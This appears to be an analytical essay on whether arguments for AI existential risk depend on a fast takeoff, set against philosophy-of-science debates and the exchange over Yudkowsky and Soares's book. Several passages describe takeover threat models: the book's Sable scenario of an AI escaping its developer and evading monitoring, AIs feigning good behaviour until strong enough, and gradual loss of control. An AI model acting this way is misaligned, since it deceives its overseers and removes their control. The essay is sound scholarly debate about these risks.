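Stanford concludes that the realist needs a criterion that doesn't rely on hindsight, one he calls "prospectively applicable" in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003). People could have applied it to a past theory in its own day, and they can apply it to current theories before anyone knows which parts will survive. In *No Refuge for Realism* (2002), he argues that nobody has produced a criterion that works. In his view, Philip Kitcher's criterion makes every theoretical claim idle, and the histories of the ether and of caloric refute Psillos's criterion. He also suspects that Psillos's approach encourages realists to decide what a past theory really said "with one eye on current theories' claims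 about nature".

A defender of an AI risk argument can fall into the same circle. Suppose she published an argument with four premises in 2010, evidence has since refuted two of them, and she now says the argument only ever needed the other two. There are six ways to choose two premises out of four, so if she had named her two in 2010 and the failures had then fallen at random, the chance that both would survive would have been one in six. Their survival would have been mildly impressive. But if she chose them after the failures, their survival was certain, and readers can't use it to judge whether she had understood her own argument.

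Peters thinks that Stanford exaggerates when he calls the match "virtually guaranteed". The parts of an old theory that today's scientists keep may be unable to explain why the old theory worked, in which case hindsight won't help the realist. Likewise, a defender who has only the speed route can't use hindsight to reach its conclusion without fast takeoff. But Peters accepts that a satisfying account is much easier to construct afterwards. He regards hindsight as a fallback for realists, and thinks that their claims are more credible if they identify the essential parts first and scientists then keep them.

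Stanford's argument supports only part of the prior-commitment test, which is deciding which premises are essential before the evidence arrives. It doesn't show that the proponents should be the ones to decide, because a logical criterion that people could apply in advance, the kind Peters wants, would also meet Stanford's demand.

### Ranking the evidence of commitment

To use the test, a critic has to show from dated texts what the proponents were committed to. Some texts are much better evidence than others.

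| Evidence, from strong to weak | Illustrative example (invented) | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the conclusion falls with the premise | "If takeoff is slow, I have no case that AI will disempower us." | Whether the author was right about her own argument |
| An observation named in advance as counting against the conclusion | "If AI stays near human level for five years, I'll think disempowerment much less likely." | How much of the case is lost, and which premise is to blame |
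| Use of the premise in a published derivation | An author argues from a rise within weeks to a shortage of time, and from that to disempowerment. | Whether she had another argument in reserve |
| Belief or emphasis | An author says in many interviews that takeoff will be fast. | Whether her conclusion had anything to do with it |

A statement of the first kind is the best evidence because the author herself has connected the premise to the conclusion, so the critic doesn't have to interpret her. An observation named in advance is nearly as good if she says it would count against the *conclusion*. If she says only that it would show that takeoff is slow, it would count against the premise but may not count against the conclusion.

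As Lakatos describes Karl Popper's view, a theory such as Marxism is scientific if its supporters will say in advance which facts would make them give it up, and pseudoscientific if they refuse. Lakatos thinks this test is too strict. He says that if Popper had asked Newtonians the same question, some of them would have been "exactly as nonplussed as are some Marxists". So an author who names no such fact may still have something at stake.

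Naming in advance a result that would refute a theory can also lead people to give up too early. William Prout proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's, and he invited others to verify or refute the idea. Chlorine's measured weight, about 35.5, seemed to conflict with it. The chemist Jean Stas decided in 1860 that the theory was "without foundations". Others blamed impure samples and kept going. In the twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford's school realised that atoms can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ in mass, so a chemically pure sample may be a mixture. In the essay in Lakatos and Musgrave, Lakatos concludes that there was never a rational reason to abandon Prout's programme. If Prout's followers had promised to abandon it over chlorine, they would have lost a good idea. Supporters of the prior-commitment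 test can accept this. People may go on working after evidence refutes something they had staked their conclusion on, but they should say that the prediction failed and what they now assume instead.

The third kind of evidence is weaker because authors use more premises than they need. Peters notes that scientists typically mention a large number of theoretical claims when they derive a result, often including some, such as the ether, that realists would like to leave out. If mentioning a claim in a derivation were enough, nearly everything in a theory would count as essential. The prior-commitment test avoids this by requiring more than a mention. But authors rarely write down what their conclusions depend on, so critics will often find that a premise they thought was central fails the test.

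Emphasis can mislead readers about what a theory rests on. In the early nineteenth century, André-Marie Ampère claimed in the title of his book on electromagnetism that he had "unequivocally deduced" the theory from experiment. According to Lakatos, he admitted near the end of the book that nobody had performed some of the experiments.

The ranking should also include statements that a premise is *not* needed. Under the prior-commitment test, Carlsmith's footnote about takeoff claims is strong evidence that a slow takeoff wouldn't defeat his argument.

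A drawback of the test is that it favours authors who don't commit themselves. If an author never says clearly whether losing a premise would change her mind, none of her premises is essential under the test, and evidence can't refute an essential premise she doesn't have. She therefore does better than a colleague who candidly said what would change her mind. Readers can correct for this by giving less credit to arguments whose authors never say what would count against them, as Popper would have recommended. But that is a judgement about the author's conduct, and it doesn't make any of her premises essential.

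### Newtonians who would have changed the law

Allan credits Musgrave (1976), in *Method or Madness?*, with showing that some supporters of Newtonian mechanics were willing to change the mathematical form of the law of gravitation when observations went against it. If Lakatos is right that supporters make a core irrefutable by decision, one would expect Newtonians to have refused to change the law.

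Allan suggests another reason why the law survived. Gravity and light both weaken with the square of the distance. At twice the distance from a lamp, the same light covers a sphere with four times the area, so each part of the sphere receives a quarter as much. Newtonians could understand gravity in the same geometrical way, and later found that electrical and magnetic forces also fit the pattern. Altering the law would have made a partly understandable force inexplicable. If Allan is right, this favours the logical-dependence side, because the law stayed in the core for what it did in the theory and not because anyone had committed to keeping it.

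The prior-commitment test doesn't depend on Lakatos's account of the decision, though. The Newtonians who were prepared to change the law had exposed it to evidence, which is closer to what the test is meant to detect than a promise to protect it. Without that account, critics can't argue that because fast takeoff was central to a body of work, the researchers behind it must have decided that everything depended on fast takeoff.

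### Reconstructing other people's commitments

Paul Feyerabend complained more generally that a historian reconstructing a programme's core has to select from a large body of writing, and that without clear rules the selection is arbitrary. Allan reports this complaint and admits he cannot answer it.

Lakatos's own histories show how this can go wrong. In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*, Lakatos says historians use a philosophy of science to reconstruct what he calls internal history, the part of the story they can present as rational by that philosophy's standards. Schindler, in *Beyond footnotes*, quotes him as saying this internal history may sometimes be a "radically improved version" of the facts. Lakatos included the spin of the electron in Bohr's programme, although Bohr never considered the idea. He also wrote that Prout knew very well about the observations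 that contradicted him, then admitted in a footnote that Prout had denied there were any. Thomas Kuhn called this sort of thing "philosophy fabricating examples".

Schindler thinks that both distortions are minor, as long as nobody pretends that Bohr accepted everything in the programme named after him. That may be right for Lakatos's purposes, but the prior-commitment test is about what particular people accepted, so the same distortion would invalidate its result. A critic who assembled an "AI risk programme" from several authors' claims, and then held each author to all of them, would have less excuse than Lakatos for making this mistake.

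A critic can limit the arbitrariness by working with dated versions, meaning arguments exactly as they appeared in one text at one time. She can decide before reading which texts will count, for example everything in which an author argues for the conclusion before a certain year, and she can report the passages that go against her as well as those that help. Feyerabend's complaint remains serious when the only evidence is emphasis or belief, because those require the most interpretation, but it has little force when an author explicitly states that the conclusion fails without the premise. The logical-dependence test has a similar problem. Its result depends on the premise pool, so a defender who fills the pool after seeing the evidence has as much freedom as a historian who selects the texts.

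### Maxwell and the ether

The physics of light is a harder case for the test because the explicit statement exists but was wrong. In his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* of 1873, James Clerk Maxwell asked where energy is after it leaves one body and before it reaches another. He couldn't conceive of it existing at a point in empty space, so he concluded that "there must be a medium or substance in which the energy exists". Physicists later gave up this medium, the ether, but kept Maxwell's equations. They now think an electromagnetic field needs no material to carry it.

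Stanford stresses that Maxwell had considered whether anything other than a material substance could do the ether's job, and had denied it. Stanford also cites the biologist August Weismann, who argued in 1892 that different cells must receive different parts of the hereditary material, since otherwise they could not develop differently. In fact almost all the cells of a body carry the same genes but use different ones. Stanford's third example is Antoine Lavoisier, who found it hard to conceive of the effects of heat without a fluid that pushes the particles of bodies apart. Physicists now explain those effects by the motion of molecules. Stanford concludes from these cases that scientists have repeatedly been wrong about what their theories needed, contrary to Psillos's claim that they are reliable judges of which parts of their theories the evidence supports.

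Maxwell thought his theory of light needed the ether, so someone applying the prior-commitment test could have rejected the theory along with the ether, and with it equations that physicists still use. An author who once wrote that AI poses no danger without a fast takeoff may have made the same kind of mistake, because she may have been unable to think of another way for AI to become dangerous. Her statement is good evidence of what she thought her argument needed, but it can't prove that she was right.

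Supporters of the test can reply that the loss of the ether refuted Maxwell's claim that energy must have a material carrier, along with every version of the theory that included it. Physicists had good reason to keep a revised version because they could test the equations by experiment without assuming anything about the ether. AI risk arguments have no comparable record of confirmed predictions about human disempowerment. When one of these arguments loses a premise, the revised argument is only as good as the reasons for whatever replaces it. This is a fair point about how much credit a revised argument deserves at the start, but supporters who make it concede that the test can't show whether the conclusion is still well supported.

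Stanford's examples are a problem for defenders too. If authors are poor judges of what their conclusions depend on, then a defender's claim today that her argument never depended on a fast takeoff deserves little more trust than her claim fifteen years ago that it did. But she can write out the argument without that premise and let other people check it.

### A field without a common creed

Maxwell could speak for his own treatise, but nobody can speak for everyone who thinks that AI might disempower humanity. People who hold this view disagree about takeoff, how AI systems will acquire their goals, and how likely the worst outcome is. A critic can always quote the author who relied most on fast takeoff, and a defender the one who relied on it least.

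The test therefore works better on one author, or one dated version of an argument, than on the field. Imagine ten authors. Three wrote that their conclusion would fail without fast takeoff, five used fast takeoff in a derivation without saying that their conclusion depended on it, and two argued for the conclusion without mentioning it. Evidence of a slow takeoff defeats the first three authors' conclusion by their own account. It also removes one published argument from each of the next five, who may have others, and doesn't affect the last two. The evidence therefore defeats the case made by at least three authors and at most eight, so it is wrong to say either that it has refuted the field or that the field never needed fast takeoff.

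Judging authors separately also has a drawback. The test is supposed to prevent an individual from keeping a conclusion by replacing the reasons for it, but a group can still do this. When evidence defeats one paper's argument, people who share its conclusion can point to another paper, and when evidence defeats that one, to a third. Nobody in the group has changed her mind or said anything dishonest, yet readers who follow the debate from outside see the same conclusion defended with one reason after another.

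Publication dates help separate the harmless cases from the troubling ones. If the two authors published before anyone had evidence about takeoff, readers could have examined their argument from the start and tried to refute it on its own premises. But if each new argument appears only after evidence has refuted the previous one, readers again cannot tell what would count against the conclusion.

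## Does the argument need a fast takeoff?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build a superintelligence, an AI far more able than people at every kind of thinking. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Soares is its president. Reviewers who shared much of their worry soon debated whether their conclusion needs a fast takeoff.

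### Two versions of a review

Collier revised her review after it appeared, but Max Harms (2025), who works at MIRI, quotes the original wording in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. IABIED is a common abbreviation of the book's title. Collier originally called the intelligence explosion a "key plank" of MIRI's story. She found it "utterly baffling" that the authors don't explain why they expect one, since she considered it "load-bearing for everything that follows".

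In the revised passage, she replaces the intelligence explosion with fast takeoff, and calls fast takeoff a key part of "previous iterations" of the story. She reports that Yudkowsky responded to the earlier version by denying that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff. She disagrees, writing that without "some radical discontinuity" it is very hard to believe the book's arguments that doom is certain and that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

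Collier uses both tests. Her remark about previous iterations applies the prior-commitment test. By her account, Yudkowsky's writings from 2005 to 2008 described a feedback loop ending in a single AI more capable than all of humanity. The loop was "essential" to the next step of the argument because it would warp whatever values people had given the AI. Yudkowsky also predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the ability of a village idiot and that of Einstein. Collier advises newcomers to read his old posts, where she says they will at least find "the real argument". Her answer to his denial applies the logical-dependence test. She thinks that without the discontinuity, the remaining premises no longer make doom certain.

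Yudkowsky may have relied on a fast takeoff in 2008 and found better premises by 2025, so his earlier view doesn't show that the book needs one. Its authors think it doesn't, but they may be wrong. Collier finds two sentences on the subject in the introduction and concludes that they left a vital premise undefended. Harms thinks it "clumsy" to criticise them for saying little about something their argument doesn't need. Counting sentences can't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't show whether the argument needs a fast takeoff.

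### The book claim by claim

Harms tries to test whether the book's argument needs a fast takeoff by using a list of its central claims written by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford. He argues that the first four claims in the table don't depend on takeoff speed, and he discusses the fifth at length. The last three answers follow from how the claims fit together and are not Harms's own.

| Claim in the book, as Wildeford summarises it | Does it need a fast takeoff? |
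|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible and will eventually arrive | No |
| AI minds are alien, and nobody knows how to give them human values | No, although people might learn how if progress were slow |
| Training can't reliably make AI systems nice | No |
| Nearly any AI will want power | No |
| People get only one chance to give a superintelligence the right values | Disputed |
| Building a superintelligence will almost certainly cause human extinction | Yes, if the "one chance" claim does and nothing else can replace it |
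| The only rational response is a global halt to large-scale AI development | Depends on how likely extinction is without one |
| At the very least, governments should prepare to be able to pause | No, since a modest risk would justify preparing |

Harms is right that not everything in the book depends on a fast takeoff. But a premise can be essential to a conclusion even if it supports only one step of the argument. The near-certainty of extinction rests partly on the claim that people get only one chance, so Collier needs to show only that this claim depends on a fast takeoff.

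Harms also cites the story in the middle of the book, in which an AI called Sable escapes from Galvanic, the company that built it, and takes over the world. He says Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose an AI that can't improve itself much, and that nothing like an intelligence explosion happens until Sable already controls the planet. The two write that they could have told a story with thousands of superhuman AIs instead of one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees with Harms and thinks Collier is arguing with "a phantom".

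If the story is plausible, it shows that AI could destroy humanity without an intelligence explosion, though a single story can't show that AI almost certainly would. Scott Alexander, who recommends the book, did not find the speed incidental. A commenter under Harms's post quotes him as saying he thinks the authors really do imagine a single AI that goes "from zero to scary too fast for anyone to notice". Alexander adds that he has argued with them about it and doesn't understand why they believe it.

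### Does Sable's story contain a jump?

In the comments under Harms's post, Collier replied that her earlier drafts had tried to distinguish between FOOM, an intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and radical discontinuity, but that she had settled on "the most extreme formulation, which I now agree is not accurate". She still argues that the book's scenario makes no sense without "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and the systems before it.

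Her evidence comes partly from the story, in which Galvanic's engineers leave Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. On her reading, Sable then realises for the first time that it wants new skills and can change itself to acquire them, and it works out how to get round its training against escaping. She also points to the authors' reasons for expecting current safety techniques to fail. She says these reasons assume that we can learn nothing about future superintelligence from those techniques, which would be strange if superintelligence developed smoothly from current systems.

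Several commenters disputed her reading of the story. One said that Sable just has more of the general ability it always had, which is to keep looking for ways to solve a problem until one works. Another quoted the book's statement that AI models had thought about avoiding retraining "as far back as 2024" and pointed out that the change in Sable comes from three technical advances by its engineers. He compared these with the changes between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, which included training with outside tools, on hard problems with room to reason, and on data from other AI systems. He thought the story was more abrupt than one should expect, but not wildly so.

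Collier had also said that Sable develops its own private language of thought, when the engineers had designed it to reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Another commenter accepted this correction but thought it hardly mattered, because Sable later develops new concepts that the company's monitoring tools can't follow, and becomes more capable in the process. But the same commenter suggested, in the book's defence, that a change to an AI could scramble its reasoning enough to defeat the monitoring without making the AI more capable. Oversight would then fail suddenly even though the AI's ability had not jumped.

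In her final version of the objection, Collier focuses on the book's contrast between an AI's "deep" capabilities and the "shallow" tricks that companies use to restrain it. She takes this contrast to mean that every restraint will fail once AI passes a certain level of intelligence, which she calls "basically a discontinuity story".

But this is a threshold in what a given ability allows an AI to do, not a discontinuity in Katja Grace's sense, which is a jump in ability well above the earlier trend. A river may rise by a steady centimetre an hour and still flood a town within minutes of topping the embankment. If Yudkowsky and Soares need only a threshold, evidence that AI improves smoothly does little to refute them. Whether safeguards are improving as quickly as AI is more relevant. Separately, Collier thinks this part of the book makes the safeguards' failure look inevitable by calling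 them shallow, without saying what a deep solution would be or how anyone could recognise one.

### One try or many?

Collier wrote in her review that if progress is slow and continuous, or even fairly fast and continuous, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot". This puzzled Harms. His best reconstruction of her reasoning is that people would practise on weaker AI systems, fail several times, and be ready when they reached a dangerous one. He agrees that practice would help, but says it wouldn't give anyone a second try at the real goal. He compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers detect so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it, even though engineers know a great deal from earlier spacecraft.

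According to Harms, the "it" in the title is a misaligned superintelligence *capable of taking over the world*. Collier objects that this makes his claim true by definition, and she doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. She argues that doing so is extremely hard and depends on the world as well as on the AI. The book's scenario relies heavily on biotechnology, and the biologists she has spoken to doubt that anyone could do what it requires without many slow experiments. She expects a wide range of ability in which AI systems surpass human experts but can't defeat humanity on their own. The outcome in that range would depend on how people, including those working with other AI systems, chose to respond.

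Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, goes further and rejects the idea that there will be an "it" at all. Without FOOM, he expects AI systems to take on more control over many years, with no single release deciding the outcome. He compares this with genetic engineering. If successive improvements gradually made people healthier and more intelligent, there would be no day on which someone created "the superhuman", although the enhanced people might eventually hold most positions of power. Developers could release imperfect systems, observe their failures and correct the next version. Barnett's example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that was openly hostile to users. Developers have largely avoided this problem in later models.

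A commenter replied that the argument doesn't assume that people get one try at the first AGI or the first superintelligence. They get one "sufficiently critical try", meaning a try with an AI so powerful that they will lose control of the world if they fail to align it. On this definition, a person who thinks people will have more than one try can take either of two positions:

- **No try will ever be critical.** At every stage, other systems and institutions will be strong enough to contain a failure. This is Barnett's position.
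- **A critical try will come, but people will be ready for it.** By then, earlier AI systems will have done much of the safety research and institutions will have improved, so success on the first attempt will be realistic.

Neither position requires AI to be harmless at first, and a slow takeoff does not by itself make either one true. Another commenter warned Barnett that people may pass the point of no return long before AI openly takes control. By the time they see that things are going badly, so much of the economy may depend on AI that stopping it is politically impossible.

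This clears up part of the disagreement. The claim that people have one critical try is a version of the containment route described earlier, so it doesn't logically require a fast takeoff. But a slow takeoff gives people more time to make sure no try is critical, or to prepare for one that is. So the danger may not require a fast takeoff, but takeoff speed may still greatly affect how large the danger is.

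### What a single try proves

Yudkowsky later defended the idea of a single try at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). In it, he complains that critics distort the warning into a claim that superintelligence "would win instantaneously because FOOM".

His examples come from engineering and war. NASA's Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years and could receive software updates by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then no longer receive updates, so nobody could fix the mistake.

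His other main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to stop a German invasion. The French expected an attack through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days and probably a week, giving them time to move troops, but the Germans got through faster. Yudkowsky imagines a French official who says that France will have many tries, since it will fight many battles and can learn as each battalion crosses the border. The official overlooks that France could recover from losing some battles but not from losing the war. This would be true even if the Germans could not win instantly. Speed matters in the example because it left France less time to react, and Yudkowsky treats it as one handicap among several.

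These examples support Yudkowsky's claim that a project can be a single try even when it unfolds gradually, but they don't show that a single try will almost certainly fail. Viking 1 operated for years before the fatal update, and he agrees that competent engineers sometimes succeed at projects of this kind. To conclude that disaster is nearly certain, he needs a further premise about how little anyone understands AI. He argues that companies building AI understand its inner workings far less than NASA understood the conditions in space. If that is true now, a slow takeoff might give people time to understand AI better, so the argument may still depend on takeoff speed.

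He answers that researchers can experiment safely only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone. Such a system, if it reasons correctly, would conclude that it can't win, so its good behaviour may reveal little about what it would do if it could. He compares this with lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. More years of safe experiments wouldn't remove this difference between the systems tested and one that could kill everyone.

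According to a commenter under the essay, most of Yudkowsky's informed critics accept that there will be a first critical try but disagree with him about how much people can learn beforehand. In the commenter's account, the critics consider two cases. If a dangerous kind of behaviour appears early, researchers can study it in weak systems. If it appears late, the earlier systems will be free of it and can do a great deal of safety research. Gradual progress helps in both cases. How much it helps depends on whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, and the commenter finds nothing in the essay to settle this. Yudkowsky's point about the ten dollars is also a problem for the second case, because an AI that is only waiting for a better opportunity may appear free of the dangerous behaviour.

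In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) calls the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of the basic risk for a general audience, but he isn't persuaded of the book's thesis. In another exchange, quoted by a commenter under Harms's post, he complains that people who argue with him keep switching between "X is true" and "X would be true even if AI improved gradually". Defenders who say that the argument never needed a fast takeoff are making the second kind of claim, so they can't support it with a reason that works only if takeoff is fast, such as a sudden change that nobody could have studied in weaker systems.

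### How strong is the conclusion?

Collier and Harms agree about a good deal. Collier says she would accept a book arguing that superintelligence carries an "unacceptably high chance" of killing everyone. She objects because Yudkowsky and Soares set out to prove that it certainly will. Progress might be gradual, and she thinks there is a strong argument that people *might* then be fine, which would be enough to defeat a claim of certainty. Harms replies that he doesn't think the book proves certainty either. He reads it as an argument that superintelligence will kill everyone, not as proof beyond reasonable doubt.

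An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Let f be the probability of a fast takeoff. Suppose that disaster is 95% likely if takeoff is fast and 50% likely if it isn't. Then:

P(disaster) = 0.95f + 0.5(1 − f) = 0.5 + 0.45f

If f is 0.8, the probability of disaster is 0.86. If new evidence lowers f to 0.2, the probability falls to 0.59. Someone who had concluded that disaster was more than 80% likely must give up that conclusion, because it requires f to be above two thirds, but someone who had concluded only that disaster was more likely than not can keep theirs. Fast takeoff is therefore essential only to the stronger conclusion.

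The weaker conclusion holds only narrowly. If evidence ruled out a fast takeoff, f would be 0 and the probability would be exactly 0.5, so the outcome would no longer be more likely than not. If the slow case were assigned 55% instead of 50%, the conclusion would hold even then.

Yudkowsky and Collier disagree mostly about this figure for the slow case. The next table keeps the fast-takeoff figure at 95% and varies the slow-takeoff figure.

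| Chance of disaster without a fast takeoff | Overall chance when f is 0.8 | Overall chance when f is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 86% | 59% |
| 10% | 78% | 27% |

Yudkowsky's denial puts him close to the first row, where takeoff speed makes no difference. For someone who accepts the last row, fast takeoff is essential even to the claim that disaster is more likely than not. That person would still give disaster a 27% chance after seeing the evidence, which many people would call unacceptably high. Collier gives no figures, but her view is consistent with any row below the first.

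The table also shows that settling which row is right requires evidence about what happens when progress is slow, not evidence about f. An example would be evidence on whether safety techniques that work on one generation of AI keep working on the next.

Some defenders would say that the argument doesn't need certainty. Zvi thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident, but that their arguments don't rely on it. He says that a large chance of a superintelligence defeating humanity is enough reason not to build one. This is a good reply to someone who wants to build it anyway, but a weaker defence of the book, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose the stronger claim. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one of the book's critics points out that a "10% chance of ruin" is not what they argue for or what he was arguing against. A defender who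 switches to that claim after losing the argument for certainty has changed the conclusion as well as the premises.

Zvi kept telling reviewers that the argument didn't rely on one premise or another, so a reader asked him for the "fair minimal set" of premises it does rely on. Zvi had come close to giving one in his reply to another reviewer, Gary Marcus. He wrote that superintelligence may come soon, that if people build it with anything like current techniques, it will pursue some goal in ways that humans are unlikely to survive, and that once it exists, it will be too late to correct a mistake. None of these premises refers to takeoff speed. However, the last is the disputed claim that humanity gets only one try, so a critic can still ask what supports it if progress is slow.

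### What earlier authors said about speed

Readers can check Collier's remark about previous iterations against the texts themselves. Harms concedes part of it, saying that a rapid intelligence explosion has been a common theme at MIRI since its early days as the Singularity Institute. This makes the premise prominent, but for the prior-commitment test, it matters more whether anyone said the conclusion depended on it.

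Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's position as the claim that a single AI might go from insignificant to able to take over the world in roughly a week. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements spread across the economy, with no one project pulling far ahead. They disagreed mainly about whether the sudden, local rise would happen, and Yudkowsky put far more effort into arguing that it would than into asking how dangerous a slow rise would be. This is strong evidence that he used fast takeoff in his argument, but weaker evidence that he thought the conclusion would fail without it, because an author who is sure of a premise has little reason to discuss what would follow if it were false.

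Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is narrower. It examines how much further ability an AI would gain by using its present ability to improve itself, and whether those gains would be large enough for an explosion. The philosopher Will MacAskill notes, in a passage quoted in the discussion of Harms's post, that Yudkowsky considered a rise within "days or seconds" in this paper. A slow rise would count against the paper's predictions. But the paper doesn't address whether people would be safe without an explosion, so it can't show that the whole case for AI risk depends on speed.

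Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) ties speed more closely to the danger. His chapter on whether doom is the default outcome begins with the possibility that the first superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Earlier in the book, he argues that one project is much more likely to get such a lead if takeoff is fast, since its competitors would have no time to catch up. Evidence of a slow takeoff therefore weakens the chapter's argument. But Bostrom also discusses outcomes in which many AI systems share power, and doesn't regard them as safe. His warning that an AI may behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending doesn't depend on speed either. Fast takeoff is therefore a major support for the book's most detailed route to disaster, but not a requirement for every danger it describes.

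Paul Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) argues that a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one. He expects people to build very useful AI systems before overwhelmingly powerful ones, so he thinks AI will start to transform the world sooner than in a fast takeoff. The essay doesn't treat a slow takeoff as a reason to stop worrying.

Christiano made this explicit a year later in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), which describes two ways to lose control gradually. In one, people use AI to pursue whatever they can easily measure, such as reported crime or company profits, and slowly lose the ability to steer towards what they actually care about. In the other, AI systems that seek influence spread through the economy and behave well as long as it benefits them, until some crisis makes many of them fail at once. Christiano thinks failure will probably not look like the familiar picture of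 an AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He writes that fast takeoff can be an important risk factor, "but I'm scared even if we have several years". He thus commits to not needing a fast takeoff, and this is the clearest commitment in any of these texts.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) lists reasons why he expects AI to kill everyone. He says that failing on the "first critical try", the first one that is really dangerous, is fatal. This claim doesn't depend on how quickly AI becomes dangerous. Elsewhere in the list, he predicts fast gains in capability and warns that they could break many safety measures at once. So in 2022 speed was still one of his dozens of reasons for pessimism, but he didn't make his conclusion depend on it.

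These texts support a limited version of Collier's claim. Fast takeoff was central to Yudkowsky's argument in 2008 and to one of Bostrom's main arguments in 2014. By 2019, a different author had published the idea that AI could be disastrous without it. Yudkowsky's formulation about a critical try dates from June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and more than three years before Collier's review, so he didn't invent it to answer her. But the 2022 date doesn't show that his 2008 argument already relied on it.

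Christiano's later view shows why his commitments shouldn't be merged with Yudkowsky's. According to the same passage from MacAskill, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn something from earlier experiments and failures. A defender can correctly cite Christiano to show that risk doesn't need a fast takeoff, but not to support near-certain doom, which he doesn't accept.

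### What has happened to the premise

The prediction about the village idiot and Einstein has held up worst of those in this dispute. Collier points out that AI has spent plenty of time between those two levels. Jeffrey Ladish, in a reply to her that Zvi quotes, defends the book against much of her review but agrees on this point. He thinks Yudkowsky's view was understandable at the time but "has turned out to be quite wrong". He adds that this matters because AI systems that aren't yet far beyond human ability might help with alignment research, which they could hardly do if they passed through that range in days.

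Zvi accepts that this is a major source of hope, but he thinks the old prediction was still more right than wrong. He expects the period between village idiot and Einstein to last years, not decades, and thinks most people make the opposite mistake and expect it to last much longer. This is a reasonable point about what people should prepare for, but it doesn't make the prediction of almost no time at all correct.

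The failed prediction was about AI crossing the range of human ability. Fast takeoff also covers what happens afterwards, when AI may be good enough to take over AI research. Slow progress through the human range doesn't rule out a rapid rise from there, because the feedback loop from AI improving AI may become strong only near the end of that range. Collier notes that AI has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a system's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Zvi answers that continuous progress isn't evidence against a future explosion. Harms makes a similar point about *AI 2027*, a scenario that extends existing trends and arrives at an explosion.

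Even MacAskill, who finds sudden large leaps unlikely, says that AI might well go from automating AI research to true superintelligence within "months or years". On Bostrom's scale that would be a moderate takeoff. It might still be too fast for people to learn from each generation of AI before the next arrives, which is what matters for the argument. MacAskill is more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky because he expects each generation to help align the one after it. Humans would first align or control a system slightly below human level, then work with that system on the next, and so on. There might be time for many such steps if the rise takes several years, but for very few if it takes two months.

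The 2026 estimates by Cunningham and colleagues, described earlier, leave open whether takeoff will be fast. If they are roughly right, the boost that each improvement in AI gives to AI research was already growing, but it would have to grow by about two thirds before acceleration could sustain itself. Even then, progress might speed up over years instead of weeks.

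## What earlier arguments claimed about human values

Collier and Harms disagree about whether the case for AI risk depends on a fast takeoff, but they agree that MIRI used to discuss one often. In a similar dispute about human values, the two sides quote the same old texts but disagree about what they mean.

By 2023, the best large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, could answer everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what their users meant. Some critics thought this refuted an old warning that machines would grant our wishes in disastrous ways because they lacked common sense. Researchers at MIRI replied that they had expected all along that machines would understand what people want but not care about it.

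Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepts part of this reply. He agrees that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. But he says they also thought a separate problem was hard, which they called value identification. Solving it requires a function that tells you how good any outcome is, with judgements close to an ordinary person's. A machine that understands human values isn't enough, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 states its judgements openly when asked, and Barnett thinks they are nearly as good as an average person's. He concludes that this problem is easier than MIRI said and that its researchers should now consider alignment somewhat easier too. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment is easy.

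### The burning building

Both sides cite a parable from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). You are in a wheelchair, and your mother is inside a burning building. You have an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't accept instructions in English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and set it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each new rule still allows some other outcome you would hate, and Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

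In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay denying that it predicts AI will misunderstand people. He says the device in the story isn't an AI, and that he would have used one if his point had been about what AIs can't do. In a longer comment, he says he was describing how much information a system's preferences must contain before it can safely have enormous power. He uses 13,333 bits as a stand-in and says that anything between a hundred and a billion would be much the same problem. The essay doesn't cover how hard it would be to put the information there, and is consistent with people typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers. He says that if someone had asked him in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict what people would want done in the story, he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes".

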